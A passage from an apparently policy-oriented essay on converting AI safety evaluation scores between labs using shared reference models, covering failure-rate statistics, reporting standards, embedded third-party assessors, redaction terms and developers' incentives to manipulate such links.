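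Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. These can also show whether evaluators need more tasks or more repetitions. On two sets of puzzles, the models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, their results were consistent for each question but varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, the results varied more when a model answered the same question again. More questions would help most in the first case, and more repetitions would help more in the second. An analyst could extend such a model to a tie by adding a term for each evaluator and another for each combination of evaluator and model. (This extension is an inference.)

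Very safe models cause a different problem, because a perfect score gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If Lab A sees no failures in 500 independent runs, the true rate in its test is probably below 0.6% (3 divided by the number of runs). An offset of 0.81 turns this limit into 1.3% on the scale of Lab B's stricter test. Even this is optimistic, because the offset comes from a model that failed in 10% to 20% of runs and may not apply to much rarer failures.

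Likewise, a reference model that never fails at one lab gives only a lower limit on the offset. If A finds no failures in 500 runs and B finds 10, the offset is probably at least 1.2. More runs would eventually help, but many would be needed. Even within a single test, it takes about 12,000 runs per model to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

### What evaluators would have to publish

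An analyst can't calculate any of this from a percentage in a press release. The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities is STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025), and they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other risks. The table combines STREAM's items with those from NIST and NAAIMES, and adds two that a tie would need.

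| What to publish | Why a tie needs it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Two versions may behave like two different models | STREAM |
| Number and type of tasks, scoring method and an example | Tests with the same name may contain different tasks | STREAM |
| The grader, and how it compares with people or other graders | Part of the offset comes from grading | STREAM |
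| Number of runs, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | The error budget depends on them | STREAM |
| Whether a score describes these tasks or all similar ones, and the statistical assumptions | The size of the standard error depends on it | NIST AI 800-3 |
| Who hosted the model, code version, settings and full logs | Others can look for faults and date any changes | NAAIMES |
| Results for every reference model and anchor task, including discarded ones | A developer could otherwise drop inconvenient links | Inference |
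| Where and when each anchor task has been used | Old tasks are more likely to have leaked | Inference |

The type of task matters more than it may seem to. McCaslin and colleagues mention that, for its o3 report, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, with open-ended ones. OpenAI explained the change, which made the test harder and more realistic. If a developer doesn't explain such a change, readers may compare scores from two different tests because the tests share a name.

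Some of these details would help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the public report. The same arrangement could work for secret anchor tasks. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers only reporting, so a well-reported test can still be a bad one. Two developers could meet every requirement in the table and still find that their offsets vary too much for a useful conversion.

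*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also proposes shared rules for recording how people have used each task and whether it has leaked. In a tie between developers, this record would serve the same purpose as a station log.

### Is a common scale worth the trouble?

Having one evaluator test every model would be simpler. In the worked example, the tie needed 2,000 runs (500 for each of four figures) and had a standard error of 0.34. If Lab B had tested both labs' models itself, it would have needed only 1,000 runs, with a standard error of 0.23 and no conversion to argue about.

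Using a single evaluator doesn't remove the variation between models, though, because its harness may suit one of the two models better. If these effects are independent and equally large everywhere, they add the same uncertainty, τ, as a tie with very many reference models. The best way to reduce it is for several evaluators to test both models and average the gaps they find. Two evaluators would reduce this part of the uncertainty to 0.71τ, and four to 0.5τ. For models already on the market, direct tests by several evaluators are therefore better than a conversion through reference models.

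Another option is to give up on a common scale and compare models only within one fixed test. Gautam and colleagues do this for buyers who have no suitable benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one AI model plays the user and probes the tested model, and another grades the conversation. Users must keep the scenarios, probing model, grader, settings and number of repetitions the same. Changing any of these creates a new instrument, and Gautam and colleagues say its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

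In tests on eight Norwegian scenarios, the tool separated ordinary models from abliterated copies almost perfectly in the main set-up. The tested model explained about 52% of the variation in scores, compared with 28% for the probing model and 25% for the grader. Each figure leaves out the variation due to the other two factors, so they don't add up to 100%. Reliable graders mostly differed over how severe a failure was, and those differences would largely cancel when a buyer subtracts one model's score from another's. The effect of the probing model didn't cancel in the same way.

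This finding implies that if two developers use different AI models to play the user, the offset between their scores is likely to vary from one tested model to the next. Sharing one probing model might improve a tie more than sharing a grader. But the evidence is limited because all the tested models came from the Qwen3.5 family, so the study can't show whether a probing model is harder on some developers' models.

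The graders weren't all interchangeable either. The smallest grader gave mild or passing marks to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated serious, while the two larger local graders did so for about 10%. GPT-5 differed from its own ratings in this way 4% of the time.

A fixed test answers a buyer's question well and requires weaker claims than a common scale does. When Gautam and colleagues compared two models for the Norwegian public sector, Borealis and Gemma 3, which one was safer depended on the category of scenario and the measure of risk. But a fixed test doesn't help interpret the scores that developers already publish, and a buyer who runs a different test next year will have to start again. Reference models would solve the second problem with little extra testing, since the buyer could run a few of them through both tests.

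### Who could test unreleased models?

Outsiders can test released models without anyone's permission. They need access to test unreleased ones, and some now have it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

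METR is the obvious candidate for a hub, since it works with both companies. It has already tested several developers' unreleased models at about the same time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. It also let any company leave the exercise without public notice. These terms may have been a reasonable way to get four competitors to take part, but they wouldn't work for a tie, which exists to make comparisons. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

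One of the new agreements also limits what can be published. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce may run some of its own tests on a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that the company uses only internally, but it may not publish results for internal models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce could therefore contribute to a tie on an internal model, but the public wouldn't see the result.

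Reference models could get around this restriction. An embedded assessor could run open-weight models through a developer's internal tests and publish only those models' results. When the developer later released its own model with a safety score, outsiders could use these results to convert the score. This arrangement is an inference, because Transluce's published terms let it review some of OpenAI's internal tests but don't mention running other companies' models through them. OpenAI might still ask Transluce to remove the open-weight models' results, because it can request redactions of non-public information.

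Redactions could easily make a tie unusable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can still use METR's overall conclusion about risk, but an analyst can't calculate an offset from it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a somewhat better agreement from Apollo Research, under which OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. For a tie, the developers should agree before the first run not to redact failure rates for reference models.

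Embedded assessors also currently have a different purpose. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to confirm or refute each developer's safety claims. This allows an assessor to look at training records and internal monitoring, which a benchmark can't cover. But if one developer claims a failure rate below 1% and another claims a rate below 2%, assessors could confirm both claims without anyone learning which model is safer. A tie would complement their work and require less access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. A quarter would also be a sensible interval for repeating a tie, since harnesses and graders change often.

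OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to help establish good practice (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Critics in the same report object to the programme's narrow scope. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a point more relevant to ties when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

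### What developers gain and lose

Lab B would welcome the first result in the worked example, because the tie removes the penalty for its strict test, which had made its model look twice as dangerous as Lab A's. Without ties, a developer that improves its grader to catch more failures gets a worse published score. The offset from a tie accounts for that change. Ties also give every participant a chance to find faults in its own harness, as Singapore's institute did when its mathematics score didn't match the American one.

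Lab A would lose its apparent lead, so it has little reason to volunteer. If developers could withdraw after seeing the results, those with lenient tests would be most likely to do so, and readers might not know they had taken part. Developers should therefore have to commit in advance, and the organiser should name any that withdraw.

A developer could also manipulate the link. Suppose Lab B made its test stricter for the reference model only, so that it found failures in 30% of runs instead of 20%. The offset would rise from 0.81 to 1.35, and the converted failure rate of B's own model would fall from 3.7% to 2.2%, although that model had not changed. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning for AI companies. An embedded assessor could prevent this kind of cheating by running the reference models and the developer's own model in random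 order through the same version of the harness, and by hiding the models' names from the grader.

The direct cost is moderate. Running ten reference models 2,000 times each takes 20,000 runs per developer for each property, which would be expensive for long agentic tasks. The developer could reuse the results for every new model until it changed its harness or grader. It would not have to reveal its own model's weights or training methods, but transcripts might show how its harness works. A developer could reduce that risk by sharing only transcripts from reference models, but this would hide any bias its grader has towards its own models.
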